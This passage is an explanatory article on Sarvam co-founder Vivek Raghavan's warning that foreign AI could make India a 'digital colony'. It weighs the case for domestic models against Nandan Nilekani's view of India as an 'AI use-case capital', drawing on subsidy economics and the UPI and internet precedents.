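# Vivek Raghavan's warning that foreign AI could make India a digital colony

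## What Raghavan said and who was speaking

Vivek Raghavan is an Indian engineer and a co-founder of Sarvam, a Bengaluru company that builds AI models for Indian languages. On 17 November 2026, in a keynote at the Bengaluru Tech Summit, he warned that India could become a "digital colony", a country that supplies data to foreign AI companies and buys back the finished service. His remedy is sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can build, run and change without another country's permission. People who use that term disagree about how much of the AI has to be built domestically.

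The strongest AI models come from the United States and China, and most other countries rent access to them. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026), the newspaper's report of the keynote, links the speech to a growing worry that the two countries will use AI as a bargaining chip. India has 1.4 billion people and 22 official languages, and hundreds of millions of Indians still use feature phones, so a chatbot designed for English speakers at a keyboard reaches only part of the population.

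### The keynote

Business Standard printed one long quotation from the speech and summarised most of the rest. In the quotation, Raghavan said that many people "are proud to say that India is the largest user of ChatGPT", the chatbot made by the American company OpenAI. He called this "not a good thing" because "We are exporting data and importing intelligence." A century ago, he said, India exported cotton and imported cloth, "and that was a colony"; now "there is a danger we may become a digital colony".

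A second report appeared the next day under the headline *India's ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (Business Today, 2026). Those are the headline writer's words, and they are milder than Raghavan's quoted claim that heavy use harms India.

Three further points appear only in the reporter's paraphrase. The first is Raghavan's objection to "renting the stack", meaning all the hardware and software behind an AI service. The second is his account of how the harm occurs. When an Indian user types a query, the data leaves the country, and companies abroad train their models on it. The models improve and attract more users, who supply more data. The third is that Sarvam, which launched a model with 105 billion parameters earlier in 2026, intends to launch one with a trillion "soon". Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count roughly measures its size. Business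 Standard listed the larger model's uses as coding, cybersecurity, biomolecules and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), which it said small models cannot handle. It gave no launch date.

In the keynote, Raghavan also named four conditions for Indians to take up AI: Indian languages, voice as the main way to use it, low data cost, and design for very large numbers of users. He granted that foreign models "have become better in Indian languages", but said that AI for India has to be native to those languages, and that almost 57 per cent of people prefer to use AI in their own language. These conditions have little to do with the warning about a digital colony, because a foreign company could meet all four and the objection about data and dependence would still stand.

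### How a model is made and run

Whether a query from India can improve a model abroad depends on the difference between training a model and running it.

Training sets a model's parameters. Sarvam's technical post, *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, names the three usual stages. In pre-training, the model works through an enormous body of text, repeatedly predicting the next token, or small piece of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more likely. According to Raghavan, the smaller of Sarvam's two models went through 16 trillion tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers continue the process on examples of good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The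 result is a foundation model, a general model that companies adapt to many uses.

Running the finished model is called inference. The model takes in the user's question as tokens and produces the answer one token at a time, without changing its parameters. A question typed in Pune therefore doesn't immediately change ChatGPT, but it can change a later version if the company keeps the conversation and uses it in further training. Raghavan's loop depends on this happening often enough to matter.

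Raghavan's co-founder, Pratyush Kumar, wants Sarvam to improve its models in the same way. Kumar, the company's chief executive, told a summit held by the broadcaster NDTV that user feedback now improves models in months rather than years, and that a company has to release its technology and "use feedback to make the models better". Both founders treat use as a source of improvement, and Raghavan's complaint is about who collects the feedback.

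The finished parameters, also called weights, are a large file of numbers. OpenAI does not release the weights behind ChatGPT, so users' words have to travel to machines that OpenAI controls. Other developers publish theirs. Anyone with enough suitable chips can download, run and modify such an open-weight model, and the queries can stay on the machines it runs on. Sarvam has published the weights of its 30-billion and 105-billion-parameter models. Downloading a model does not give the user its training data, or the skill and computing power to make the next version.

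The trade publication CIOL reported that some observers doubt a model can be sovereign once its weights are public and developers anywhere can alter their copies. Under the definition given above, it can, because the publisher can still run and change the model. The publisher gives up exclusivity, which matters for military secrets and profits but is different from independence.

### What a country might own

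An AI service has several layers, and a country can own some while renting others. Raghavan described them in an interview for Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment*, published in March 2026. He put energy at the bottom, followed by chips, especially the GPUs used to train and run most AI models. Next are the data centres and their software, which run large numbers of these chips efficiently. Models sit above that, then the platforms that coordinate models, and finally the applications that a bank clerk or a farmer uses.

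On chips, he acknowledged, "We are not in that race today". India will have to import them, he said, though this might change in perhaps five years. He called running imported systems at scale another gap. Sarvam competes in models, but he said that "Sovereignty has to be built across all these layers", and by that test neither India nor Sarvam has sovereignty.

Official descriptions are less careful. The Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, described Sarvam's system in *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) as developed end to end within the country, computing infrastructure included. Yotta Data Services, a data-centre company, provided the machines in India, but their 4,096 H100 chips came from the American firm Nvidia. According to an Nvidia case study, Sarvam also used the company's networking equipment, software libraries and Nemotron datasets.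 Using those datasets appears to conflict with Raghavan's statement to an audience in February that his models had "no data dependency on anyone else". The case study does not say how much of the training drew on them, so this may be a small exception. Still, "built in India" is a more accurate description of where the work happened than of where the parts came from.

### Earlier versions of the warning

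Raghavan had been giving the warning for nine months before the Bengaluru speech, and it changed on the way.

The earliest version of the warning found dates from 20 February 2026, when Raghavan spoke at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which drew delegations from more than 100 countries. Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026) carries a transcript. Raghavan said AI is a core technology that India has to understand from the foundations up; otherwise "we will become a digital colony which is dependent on other countries". The news agency PTI reported the same remark that day, in a story carried by NewsDrum (2026). He argued that leads in chip speed or model size are temporary, and that in the long run "sovereignty will always trump technical leads that are short term". As evidence, he cited Aadhaar, India's digital identity system,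 where he said open-source technology built by Indians had replaced proprietary products.

The February warning was about depending on others for something essential, and it could be right even if no company ever trained a model on Indian queries. That transcript contains no mention of ChatGPT or cotton, and no claim that foreign companies use Indian data to improve their models.

The phrase "technological colonisation" comes from the March interview with Business Today, in Raghavan's Bengaluru office days after the summit. He said that without its own AI capability, India risked being merely a consumer in a future that others shape. The magazine repeated the phrase on 15 June in *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (Business Today, 2026). After the interview, the US government had restricted access to some advanced AI, which in the magazine's view lent weight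 to what he had said.

The phrase "digital colony" reappeared in the autumn. On 26 October, Business Today's *India risks becoming a 'digital colony' without its own AI foundations* (2026) reported it from a talk in which Raghavan urged students to experiment, retrain and build sovereign systems. Hindustan Times' *Sarvam AI co-founder warns India risks becoming a 'digital colony'* (2026) followed five days later, quite possibly covering the same talk, and included user data among his concerns, alongside reliance on foreign platforms. By 14 November the Financial Times had used the phrase in a headline, "India pins hopes on AI start-up to avoid becoming 'digital colony'", and the Swedish news site Techkoll listed that article as a source for its own on Sarvam's state support and funding (2026). In the keynote on 17 November, Raghavan made the data claim central and illustrated it with the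 cotton trade.

Others have used the phrase too. A George Mason University essay on India's national AI strategy discusses whether the country will become a global "AI garage" or remain a dependent "digital colony". On the Indian news site The Wire, another critic used the phrase to criticise "AI hubs" in India run by global corporations, writing that "Hosting is not the same as owning". The distinction is useful because a foreign company's data centre in India would keep the data in the country without reducing the dependence that worried Raghavan in February.

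### Raghavan, Kumar and their company

Raghavan holds a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering from Carnegie Mellon University, according to SEMICON India's *Vivek Raghavan*, a speaker's biography. He returned to India from Silicon Valley and, by his own account, has spent most of the past fifteen years on Aadhaar. TDU's *Dr Vivek Raghavan*, the citation for an honorary degree, lists his posts at the Aadhaar authority as chief product manager and biometric architect, so he worked on the part of the system that recognises people by their bodies. Before Sarvam, he also worked on Indian-language AI as chief mentor to AI4Bharat, an open-source project, and as an adviser to Bhashini, the government's translation programme. He was also chief AI evangelist at the EkStep Foundation, an Indian non-profit, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Vivek Raghavan* (2024).

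Kumar co-founded AI4Bharat and is an adjunct faculty member at the Indian Institute of Technology, Madras. He and Raghavan started Sarvam in 2023. That December the company raised $41 million in a round led by the venture firm Lightspeed, according to Entrepreneur India's *AI Firm Sarvam Turns Unicorn After USD 234M Series B Funding*, and by March 2026 it had raised $54 million in total.

The next round was much larger. Sarvam AI's *Announcing Series B* (2026), published on 15 June 2026, reported that the company had raised $234 million as the first part of a planned $300 million, at a valuation of $1.5 billion including the new money. HCLTech, a large Indian IT-services company, put in $150 million, nearly two thirds of the sum so far. Bessemer Venture Partners joined, and the earlier investors Khosla Ventures and Peak XV Partners invested again. Lightspeed did not, and Sarvam gave no date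 for the remaining $66 million, as Business Today (2026) noted. The money is meant to pay for computing power and the next large model. The June announcement said this model would be for coding, cybersecurity and agentic work (tasks of many steps that the software carries out by itself), but did not mention a trillion parameters.

Sarvam sells speech recognition, synthetic voices, translation and document reading, along with systems that hold phone conversations and an office assistant called Indus Cowork. In June the company said its platform handled more than two million conversations a day. It also said it had collected data by voice from 17 million farmers for the agriculture ministry and run a renewal campaign that reached 45 million policyholders of one insurer. These figures measure activity and don't show how well the calls went.

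The state is Sarvam's customer, sponsor and part-owner. The Aadhaar authority, where Raghavan used to work, has hired the company for voice services and fraud alerts, and the state governments of Odisha and Tamil Nadu are planning data centres with it. In October 2026 Sarvam agreed a framework for bringing AI into the army, navy and air force with the headquarters that coordinates them. The government sponsors Sarvam through the IndiaAI Mission, its AI programme, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of about ₹10,300 crore over five years (a crore is ten million). Among other things, the Mission pays for a shared pool of GPUs and lets selected Indian companies train models on it at subsidised rates. Sarvam is one of twelve organisations chosen to build foundation models. In February Raghavan said that training his models would not have been possible without the Mission's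 grant of GPU time, though it was not strictly a grant. Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission's Foundational LLMs* reports that Kumar, after critics asked why a subsidised company was keeping its models closed, explained that the government supplies computing and receives shares in return.

### What Sarvam stands to gain

Sarvam sells what Raghavan tells India to buy. Its home page advertises a platform that is "Sovereign by design", and in March he named government bodies and companies with large field forces as its most likely sources of revenue. Few firms would profit more than Sarvam if ministries and banks came to regard ChatGPT as a danger to the nation. The four conditions in his keynote, which include Indian languages and low cost, also closely resemble Sarvam's product list.

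Raghavan has sometimes drawn the link himself. Just after the February keynote, BestMediaInfo asked him why the media company JioStar had chosen to work with OpenAI rather than an Indian firm such as his. He replied that this was a question for Jio, then added, "Now is the time to invest in Indian companies". On 16 June, the day after the funding announcement, he argued in Business Today's *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional* (2026) for national spending on models, computing and talent. Eight days before the Bengaluru speech, Sarvam named Sashikumar Sreedharan, who had run Google Cloud in India, as president and chief business officer. Business Today's *Sarvam's next big bet* (2026) took the appointment as a sign that the company's priorities were moving from research towards sales.

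Raghavan's financial interest in Sarvam doesn't make him wrong. His years on Aadhaar and on public language projects suggest that he held something like this view before he had a financial stake in it, and someone who believes India needs its own models might well start a company to build them. Anyone can check his argument from the history of the cotton trade, but his claims about Sarvam's quality, or about what foreign companies do with Indian data, need evidence from someone who gains nothing by them.

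Sarvam now also earns money when Indians use foreign models, provided they use them on its machines. On the day of the keynote, it opened Token Factory, a service that runs its own and foreign open-weight models on GPUs in India. A week later, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan pointed out in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* that several of the foreign models are Chinese.

### Three positions, four disputed questions

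Raghavan argues that India has to build its own models, even though others are ahead now. His best-known opponent is Nandan Nilekani, chairman of the IT company Infosys and, like him, a veteran of Aadhaar, the identity system whose chief architect Nilekani was. Nilekani has championed India as the "AI use-case capital" of the world, and he thinks the country should take the best models from anywhere and concentrate on using them well. Token Factory supports a third approach, which is to download open-weight models from abroad and run them on machines in India. In *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, the columnist Bordoloi (2026) considered whether Sarvam's turn to those models means that India has missed its chance in AI, and reached a hopeful conclusion.

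Which course is best depends largely on four questions. Do conversations with Indian users improve foreign models, as Raghavan's loop requires? Is the trade in data and AI services enough like the colonial trade in cotton and cloth to justify the same alarm? Could a foreign government or company cut India off from the AI it has come to rely on? Can India build good enough models at a cost it can bear? A yes to the first question would count against sending queries abroad, but it would not show that India has to train the models itself, since a Chinese model on a server in Mumbai would also keep the queries in India. Raghavan's case for training models in India depends on the last two questions.

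## The case for India building its own models

Raghavan values sovereignty over technical leads in the long run, and in March he told Business Today that he meant longer than ten years. He does not claim that Indian models are the best available or soon will be. He became more urgent in June, after the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to stop foreigners using its two most advanced models. "We can't rely on anybody else as far as this is concerned", he told Business Today that month. He also said that the United States and China were "way ahead" and that India therefore had to catch up, probably with more investment than it was making. His opponents cite the same gap to argue that India should buy foreign AI instead.

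Raghavan argues for Indian models on grounds of control, skills, strategic fields and bargaining power. These arguments don't all support building the same kind of model, and a reader can accept one and reject another.

### Control and skills

Reacting to the June order, Kumar wrote that AI users "should not confuse access with ownership, or adoption itself as advantage", Business Today reported. A customer with access can use a model only as long as the supplier and the supplier's government allow it, while an owner can keep running it. Kumar warned that anyone whose main technical advantage has "external control loops" must accept being vulnerable.

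The distinction matters most when the customer is the state. According to the Press Information Bureau, Sarvam's system for the Aadhaar authority is meant to run on the authority's own machines and speak to people in ten Indian languages about their enrolment. If a foreign company ran the model behind such a service, it could retire the version that officials had tested, raise the price or obey an order to stop providing it. In September Kumar said in Business Standard's *India will lead in AI adoption, scale over next decade* (2026) that India needs data centres beyond the reach of the US Patriot Act, a 2001 law that widened American investigators' powers to obtain records from companies.

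This is a good argument for running models in India, but a weaker one for training them there. Kumar defines sovereign AI as "being able to use and improve AI systems within their own perimeters". An agency can do both with a downloaded Chinese open-weight model. But if the Chinese developer stopped publishing new models, India would need people who know how to train one from scratch.

Kumar said in March that Sarvam measures its progress mainly by how much of the knowledge needed to build a competitive language model it has developed in-house. Much of that knowledge is practical, such as how to choose which text to train on, keep thousands of chips working together when some of them fail, and notice early that an expensive training run is going wrong. In *India needs a sovereign AI ecosystem* (2025), a column for Business Today, Raghavan wrote that local talent would allow India to "advance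 across successive generations of AI systems". He had already told Rohit Chintapali in *Making GenAI For India Scale* (2025) that breakthroughs like those of DeepSeek, a Chinese latecomer, had shown that progress was no longer confined to Silicon Valley.

The best reason to train models in India is that it builds skills there, though the pool of skilled people is still small. Kumar said that 30 to 40 people at Sarvam worked on models in March, with about 15 of them in the core group building the language models. A foreign laboratory could hire half of that group in a month. India gains a lasting capability only if the knowledge spreads beyond one company, through published work and engineers who change jobs.

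### Strategic fields and bargaining power

The trillion-parameter model has a different purpose. In July Kumar said it was for coding, cybersecurity, simulation and scientific research. Business Standard later listed biomolecules and additive manufacturing instead of the last two. Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that Kumar expected the model within six months, which would mean by the end of January 2027. A larger model can hold more specialised knowledge and usually handles long chains of reasoning better. Finding a flaw in a bank's software requires more knowledge and reasoning than telling a caller when a pension will arrive.

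Cybersecurity is one reason a country might want to own such a model. In Free Press Journal's *India Needs Strong AI Defence Capabilities Amid Rising Risks*, Kumar said of AI, "This is a weapon system now", and called for "a defence layer" of India's own. An Indian bank that uses a foreign company's model to search its software for security holes sends that software to the company's machines, and loses the tool if the company's government objects.

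This argument requires a stronger model from Sarvam than the others do. A model somewhat behind the best can run a call centre well, but a defender with a weaker model than the attacker's may miss the flaw that the attacker finds. The argument is also in tension with Raghavan's remark in March that smaller, more efficient models will matter because power will be scarce. Sarvam is in effect pursuing two projects, cheap models for public services and a very large one for strategic work, and success at the first would be poor evidence that it can manage the second.

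In his 2025 column, Raghavan wrote that India should claim a "seat at the table" and that the aim was "not to decouple from the rest of the world". An Indian model would give the country bargaining power even if it did not equal the best American one, because a buyer with a tolerable alternative can refuse bad terms. Banks and ministries would need to be able to keep working with it if talks with Washington or Beijing failed.

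India's reliance on imported chips weakens this argument. Dhruvaraj (2026) reported in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* that Nvidia, which supplies Sarvam's chips, also put $75 million into the company's latest funding round. Even if the American government couldn't withhold the model, it could still withhold the next shipment of chips. The chips already installed would keep working, so a domestic model would give India time, perhaps several years.

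### Four conditions for wide use

Raghavan's four conditions for adoption were Indian languages, voice, low data cost and design for scale. On language, he said in the keynote that "Most AI is English first", a concern with a technical basis. Developers choose a model's tokens from common sequences of letters in sample text. If the sample is mostly English, a common English word becomes one token while a Tamil word breaks into several, so the same sentence takes longer and costs more to process in Tamil. Developers, including those at foreign companies, can reduce this difference by adding more Indian-language text to the sample.

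Voice matters because many Indians would rather speak than type and because, as Raghavan said in March, the last step of a sale or service "almost always happens in voice and in a local language". India has 22 official languages and, according to Business Standard, 6,000 dialects. The government's press office says Sarvam's speech recognition covers all 22 official languages, works with poor telephone audio and can process speech that mixes languages.

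"Low data cost" is Business Standard's wording and presumably refers to the price users pay for mobile data. An ordinary phone call avoids that cost, and so does a small model that runs on the phone itself, an approach Raghavan recommended in 2025. The AI must also be cheap. In July Sarvam priced its 105-billion-parameter model at $0.80 per million tokens, against $4.50 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and $9 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Sarvam made the comparison itself, and it means little unless its model's answers are about as good. Tanuj Bhojwani, head of People+AI, a community that applies AI to social problems, expects the gap to widen. He argued in Outlook Business' *Changemakers 2024* that foreign companies have invested billions and will raise their dollar prices when they need the money back.

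Design for scale is harder to check from outside. Dhruvaraj reported that Sarvam claimed 10 million API calls (requests from other companies' software) a day in July. By September, Business Standard was quoting a figure of 400 million from Kumar. Usage is unlikely to have grown fortyfold in under two months, so one of the figures is probably wrong or counts something else.

Raghavan argues that foreign companies would fail to meet these conditions because AI for India has to be "native" to its languages. That is hard to reconcile with how many people in India already use foreign chatbots. ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users there by May 2026, equal to nearly a quarter of the population, and Gemini had 229 million, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower that Dhruvaraj cited.

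A commercial explanation is more convincing. Indians spent about ₹112.8 crore on ChatGPT's app between April and June, or roughly ₹3.40 per monthly user for the whole quarter. At that level of revenue, a foreign company has little reason to pay for recordings of a dialect whose speakers are poor. Sarvam has the same problem, however. If no company can profit from these users, someone has to pay a company to serve them, most obviously the state.

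### Supporters outside Sarvam

The Indian government supports building domestic models. At the February summit Amit Shah, the home minister, said that Sarvam shows why the future belongs to India, because it brings technology to every citizen. The government's Press Information Bureau, which reported the remark, also made an argument close to Raghavan's, that home-built models protect "strategic autonomy" and have to learn from Indian languages and local data. By August 2026 the government had chosen 20 proposals for Indian foundation models and approved subsidised computing for 237 projects, the news agency ANI reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

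IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw told newly selected teams in 2025 to aim for the global top five in their sectors. Speaking about giving more Indians access to technology and computing, he said, "Technology should not be left in the hands of a few", according to the government's e-governance division, NeGD (2025). That goal fits awkwardly with Raghavan's request in June that policymakers and investors back a handful of "national champions" with long-term capital.

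Jaspreet Bindra, founder of the firm AI & Beyond, supports the effort on narrower grounds. Bindra told Business Today in March that size mattered less than India now having a capability "built in-house", but also thought that Indians "take too much pride in frugality" and that the teams needed far more money. An industry figure in Entrepreneur India's *Anthropic Ban Sparks India Inc.’s Call for Sovereign AI* praised Sarvam's research but estimated that entering the race for the latest models would cost more than $100 billion, and did not want the government to spend even tens of billions on it. This person thought the money had better uses and that Indian organisations should adopt smaller Indian and Chinese open models.

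### Paying for an industry to learn

Economists call the reasoning behind such subsidies the infant-industry argument. A new industry in a latecomer country has high costs because its workers and managers lack experience. They can gain experience only by producing, but established foreign firms undersell them before they have learned enough. A tariff, an import ban or a subsidy keeps the newcomers in business while their costs fall. Alexander Hamilton made a version of the argument for American manufacturers in 1791, and Friedrich List made one for German industry in 1841.

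India subsidises its AI developers and leaves ChatGPT on sale, so taxpayers pay for the developers' learning and users don't have to put up with a worse product. The government pays the full computing cost of training a foundation model and 40 per cent for other uses, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

Many protected industries never became competitive, and economists usually apply two tests before recommending help. John Stuart Mill's test is that the industry must eventually survive without help. Charles Bastable added that the later gains must repay the cost of the help, with interest.

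To pass Mill's test, Sarvam would have to pay full price for its GPUs and still win customers against OpenAI and Google. Its revenue grew quickly from a very small base, rising from ₹1.5 crore in the financial year 2025 to ₹45.1 crore in 2026. ChatGPT's app took two and a half times as much from Indians in a single quarter. Government contracts would count towards the test only if officials would have chosen Sarvam in an open contest. Hemant Mohapatra of Lightspeed, an investor in Sarvam, says local hosting rules give the company an advantage with banks and public bodies. But he says large companies test suppliers against each other: "These are not default wins". BasisPoint Insight's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Gets a Tailwind from Sarvam’s Round* adds that Sarvam's usage figures don't establish repeat business, and that few companies anywhere earn lasting profits from training foundation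 models.

The Indian company Krutrim set out to build its own language models and chips but has already switched to renting out computing power. It reported revenue of about ₹300 crore for the 2026 financial year, according to Entrepreneur India's *Krutrim Shifts to AI Cloud, Reports INR 300 Cr Revenue in FY26* (2026). Sarvam's Token Factory is a step in the same direction. Companies can survive this way even if the industry that the subsidy was meant to create fails.

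The government has put its financial and computing support for Sarvam at ₹246.72 crore. If public money could earn 7 per cent a year elsewhere, passing Bastable's test would require benefits worth about ₹485 crore if they all arrived ten years later. That is a small amount for a country of India's size, and part of the return may come from shares. The state expected to receive 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*. At the June valuation of $1.5 billion, that stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. The support comes to about $25 million to $27 million at 90 to 100 rupees to the dollar, so the state could roughly break even on paper. The cost of later models is a harder question, because a stronger foreign model can make an Indian one out of date before it has produced any return.

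Private investors have also put about $349 million into Sarvam since 2023. If the company kept all the gains from its learning, those investors could finance the learning without the state. The case for public money therefore depends on gains that Sarvam cannot keep, such as engineers who leave to start other companies, published weights that rivals build on, and a fallback for ministries in a crisis.

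Critics doubt that the subsidies are designed to produce such gains. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan cite an analysis by ThePrint, which found that by early October model builders had received about 83 per cent of the Mission's committed computing subsidies, while researchers, students and fellows had received 0.8 per cent. They accept that supporting model builders is legitimate, but think an industry also needs many small experiments, including failed ones. Raghavan would presumably reply that training runs are so expensive that dividing the subsidies evenly would leave nobody with enough. Both points have merit, but 0.8 per cent is very little for the people most likely to spread what they learn.

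Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, objects to subsidising computing at all. He argues that chips get cheaper without India's help and are nearly worthless after about eight years, whereas India's many languages give it an advantage in data. He is right about the chips, but if India waited until 2031 for cheaper computing, its engineers would miss five years of practice.

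### The UPI precedent

Supporters most often cite the Unified Payments Interface (UPI) as evidence that India can build its own models. UPI, which the National Payments Corporation of India launched in 2016, moves money between bank accounts by phone. Customers of different banks can pay each other within seconds through any app that follows the common rules.

At their first meeting with one investor, Sarvam's founders asked what it would take to build "a UPI for AI in this decade", according to Peak XV's *Sarvam's Mission to Build a UPI for AI* (2023). In his 2025 column, Raghavan called Aadhaar and UPI a "proven blueprint". He told Outlook Business in February that UPI had become better than similar systems in many other countries, but said of Sarvam, "We have not proven anything yet".

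UPI shows that Indian engineers and officials can build something that hundreds of millions of people use and trust. It may also help distribute AI. Nipun Kalra of BCG X, the technology arm of the consultancy BCG, told Business Today that India's public digital systems could carry AI updates to 1.4 billion people "overnight". Even if that is optimistic, a voice assistant is more useful if it can check an Aadhaar record and take a UPI payment.

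The precedent is a much weaker guide to building models. A payment network gains value as more people join it, because each member can pay more people. Once most banks and shops have joined, a rival struggles to lure them away, and the operator mainly has to keep the system fast and secure. A language model has little of this protection. A shopkeeper in Lucknow can switch from an Indian chatbot to ChatGPT without persuading any customers to switch too. The developer has to keep improving the model, sometimes by training a new one from scratch, while competitors with far more money release new versions every few months.

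*Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the government's Economic Survey, acknowledges that training advanced models takes ever more capital, computing, data and energy, which favours "a small set of firms". UPI required agreement among banks and good engineering, both of which India could supply without having to outspend Google.

Google runs one of the most popular UPI apps. India controls the shared rules and lets companies from anywhere compete under them. Raghavan told Outlook Business that he measures success by whether "the last citizen" can get any service through a simple interface. If India followed UPI's example, it could pursue that goal by setting common standards for voice services and public data, and letting each service use whichever model works best, Indian or foreign.

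## The case for using the best models from anywhere

Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of Infosys, recommends something close to letting each service across India use whichever model works best. At a policy forum in New Delhi on 6 August 2026, he said that the West concentrates on larger models, more chips and more data centres, but that "infrastructure eventually gets commoditised". He meant that rival suppliers end up selling much the same thing, so prices fall and profits move to companies that build useful applications on top. That is why he believes India can become the "AI use-case capital of the world", the news agency IANS reported in *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution* (2026).

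A use case is a particular job that AI does for someone. *Unlocking India's Potential with AI* (Nilekani and Bhojwani, 2023) describes an illiterate welfare applicant who depends on somebody else to read, write and deal with the bureaucracy. A program that explains the rules aloud and fills in the form would be a use case, and the applicant would have little reason to care who trained its model.

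In February 2026 Nilekani said that the work should start from users, by helping a billion people learn better, giving them better healthcare and raising the earnings of half a billion farmers. He admitted that "diffusion is difficult", meaning that it is hard to spread a technology through an economy (Business Today, 2026). In March he added that people must be able to afford AI in rupees rather than dollars, according to Business Today.

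He kept to this view after June, when the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models from foreign users. "You cannot bottle this technology", he told a Bloomberg forum in October. He expected many more chips and a huge number of companies, with no single winner, according to IANS's *India will lead in how AI is diffused, delivered* (2026). That forecast is about the whole market and would be little help to a hospital on the day its own supplier withdrew.

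Nilekani also has a commercial interest. Infosys earns money by fitting technology, much of it made by others, into its clients' businesses, so it does well if models become cheap and installing them remains hard.

Nilekani and Raghavan have similar goals for AI but disagree about whether India has to make the models itself. Neither man treats ChatGPT's popularity as a measure of success, and Nilekani asks instead whether farmers earn more. Both want AI to reach hundreds of millions of Indians, mostly by voice, which Nilekani considers the only practical interface for digital equality, according to Business Standard. Raghavan also worked for the EkStep Foundation, which BQ Prime's *Nandan Nilekani Says India To Be AI Use-Case Capital Of World* describes as Nilekani's non-profit.

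"Diffusion" is a loose term. After the February summit, Harvard's Ash Center asked whether the word meant the number of people with access to AI tools, the number of local entrepreneurs building on them, or the share of the economy that AI has reached. ChatGPT's many Indian users are evidence only of access.

### Why a country might buy what it could make

David Ricardo explained in 1817 why a country can gain from buying goods it could make itself. It should concentrate on the work where its advantage is greatest or its disadvantage smallest, and trade for the rest. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it applies even if foreigners are better at everything.

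Suppose an American team and an Indian team of the same size can each spend a year improving models, building applications, or doing some of both.

| Team | Model upgrades in a year | Applications in a year | Applications given up for one upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Indian | 2 | 16 | 8 |

If the Indian team makes one upgrade itself, the work takes half the year and leaves time for eight applications. If it instead builds 16 applications and trades four of them for an American upgrade, it ends the year with the upgrade and 12 applications. The American team forgoes building two applications to make the upgrade and receives four in return. Both teams gain, although the American team is better at both jobs.

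Any price between two and eight applications would leave both sides better off. A single supplier could charge almost eight, while several suppliers with similar models would undercut one another until the price approached two. Nilekani's case therefore depends heavily on his forecast that many companies will compete. It also helps his case that a company can sell a trained model to every country at once, so each buyer pays only a small part of the cost of training.

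The argument is vulnerable because the example assumes that the Indian team will always make two upgrades a year. The case for subsidising Sarvam is that practice would raise that number. Lack of practice could also lower it. If Indian engineers stopped training models, they might eventually have to give up 12 applications to make one upgrade, and a foreign supplier without rivals could then demand nearly 12 applications for each of its own.

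Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, draws on history to reach a conclusion similar to Nilekani's. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which Fortune (2025) applied to India, he argues that leadership depends less on breakthroughs than on the ability to absorb technology and use it at scale. A country that took his advice would want engineers throughout its economy who can adapt a model to a factory or a bank, and ordinary engineering colleges might produce more of them than one enormous training run would.

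The Indian government subsidises domestic models, yet its own economists doubt the value of pursuing the largest ones. The Economic Survey of January 2026 places the country's comparative advantage in applications, domestic data and skilled people, and calls complete technological self-sufficiency "neither feasible nor efficient". The economists also simulated ten years of data-centre building. Even with plentiful finance and strong demand, many operators in the simulation spent much of the period waiting for GPUs, because global supply limited how fast they could build. The simulation was a stress test, not a forecast, but it suggests that computing capacity would not grow in proportion to the subsidy.

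These economists only partly agree with Nilekani, though. They write that "passive consumption is the riskiest position of all" and that reliance on foreign multinationals would leave India exposed to changes in geopolitics. They recommend many small models for particular sectors, preferably open ones that run on local machines. They also grant that India's current work on larger models will produce useful know-how.

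### The internet as a precedent

Bordoloi thinks the race to build leading models is too crowded, expensive and fast for a newcomer. He would rather India follow the approach it took when the internet arrived. He wrote that the country succeeded then through services such as outsourced back offices and software work, without trying to reinvent the network or the computer.

The resulting industry has revenue of around $265 billion a year and contributes nearly 7 per cent of GDP, according to *Technology Services Reimagination Ahead* (2026) from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. *The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026) puts its workforce at roughly 5.4 million people.

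Indian firms made a great deal of money installing and maintaining proprietary American software, including databases and accounting systems. They prospered even though they depended on companies such as Oracle and Microsoft for decades. This history is a reply to critics who might object that OpenAI owns ChatGPT, while nobody owned the internet's basic rules.

A more serious weakness in the analogy is that AI can do some of the work that the internet allowed Indians to sell to distant clients. NITI Aayog lists automation by AI, economic uncertainty and stronger competition among the reasons the industry's growth has slowed to 4 to 5 per cent a year. On its current path, the industry would fall $250 billion to $300 billion short of the annual revenue that NITI Aayog wants by 2035. The Economic Survey says foreign firms may no longer need India for work they used to send there.

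The World Bank has found early signs of this in South Asia, where multinationals and firms in global supply chains have cut hiring more sharply than domestic firms, according to Mukherjee (2026), in *India Will Become A Leader In Applied AI*. Nilekani dismisses predictions of doom for companies like Infosys as "disaster marketing" and expects them to get more work. In August, however, he said that large companies would probably become "net job losers" and that small businesses would create the new jobs. Both could be true if Infosys wins more work and does it with fewer people, but India's graduates would then depend on small businesses for new jobs.

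A domestic model would not solve this problem. An American bank can automate its back office with an American model whatever Sarvam builds.

### What a weaker model costs its users

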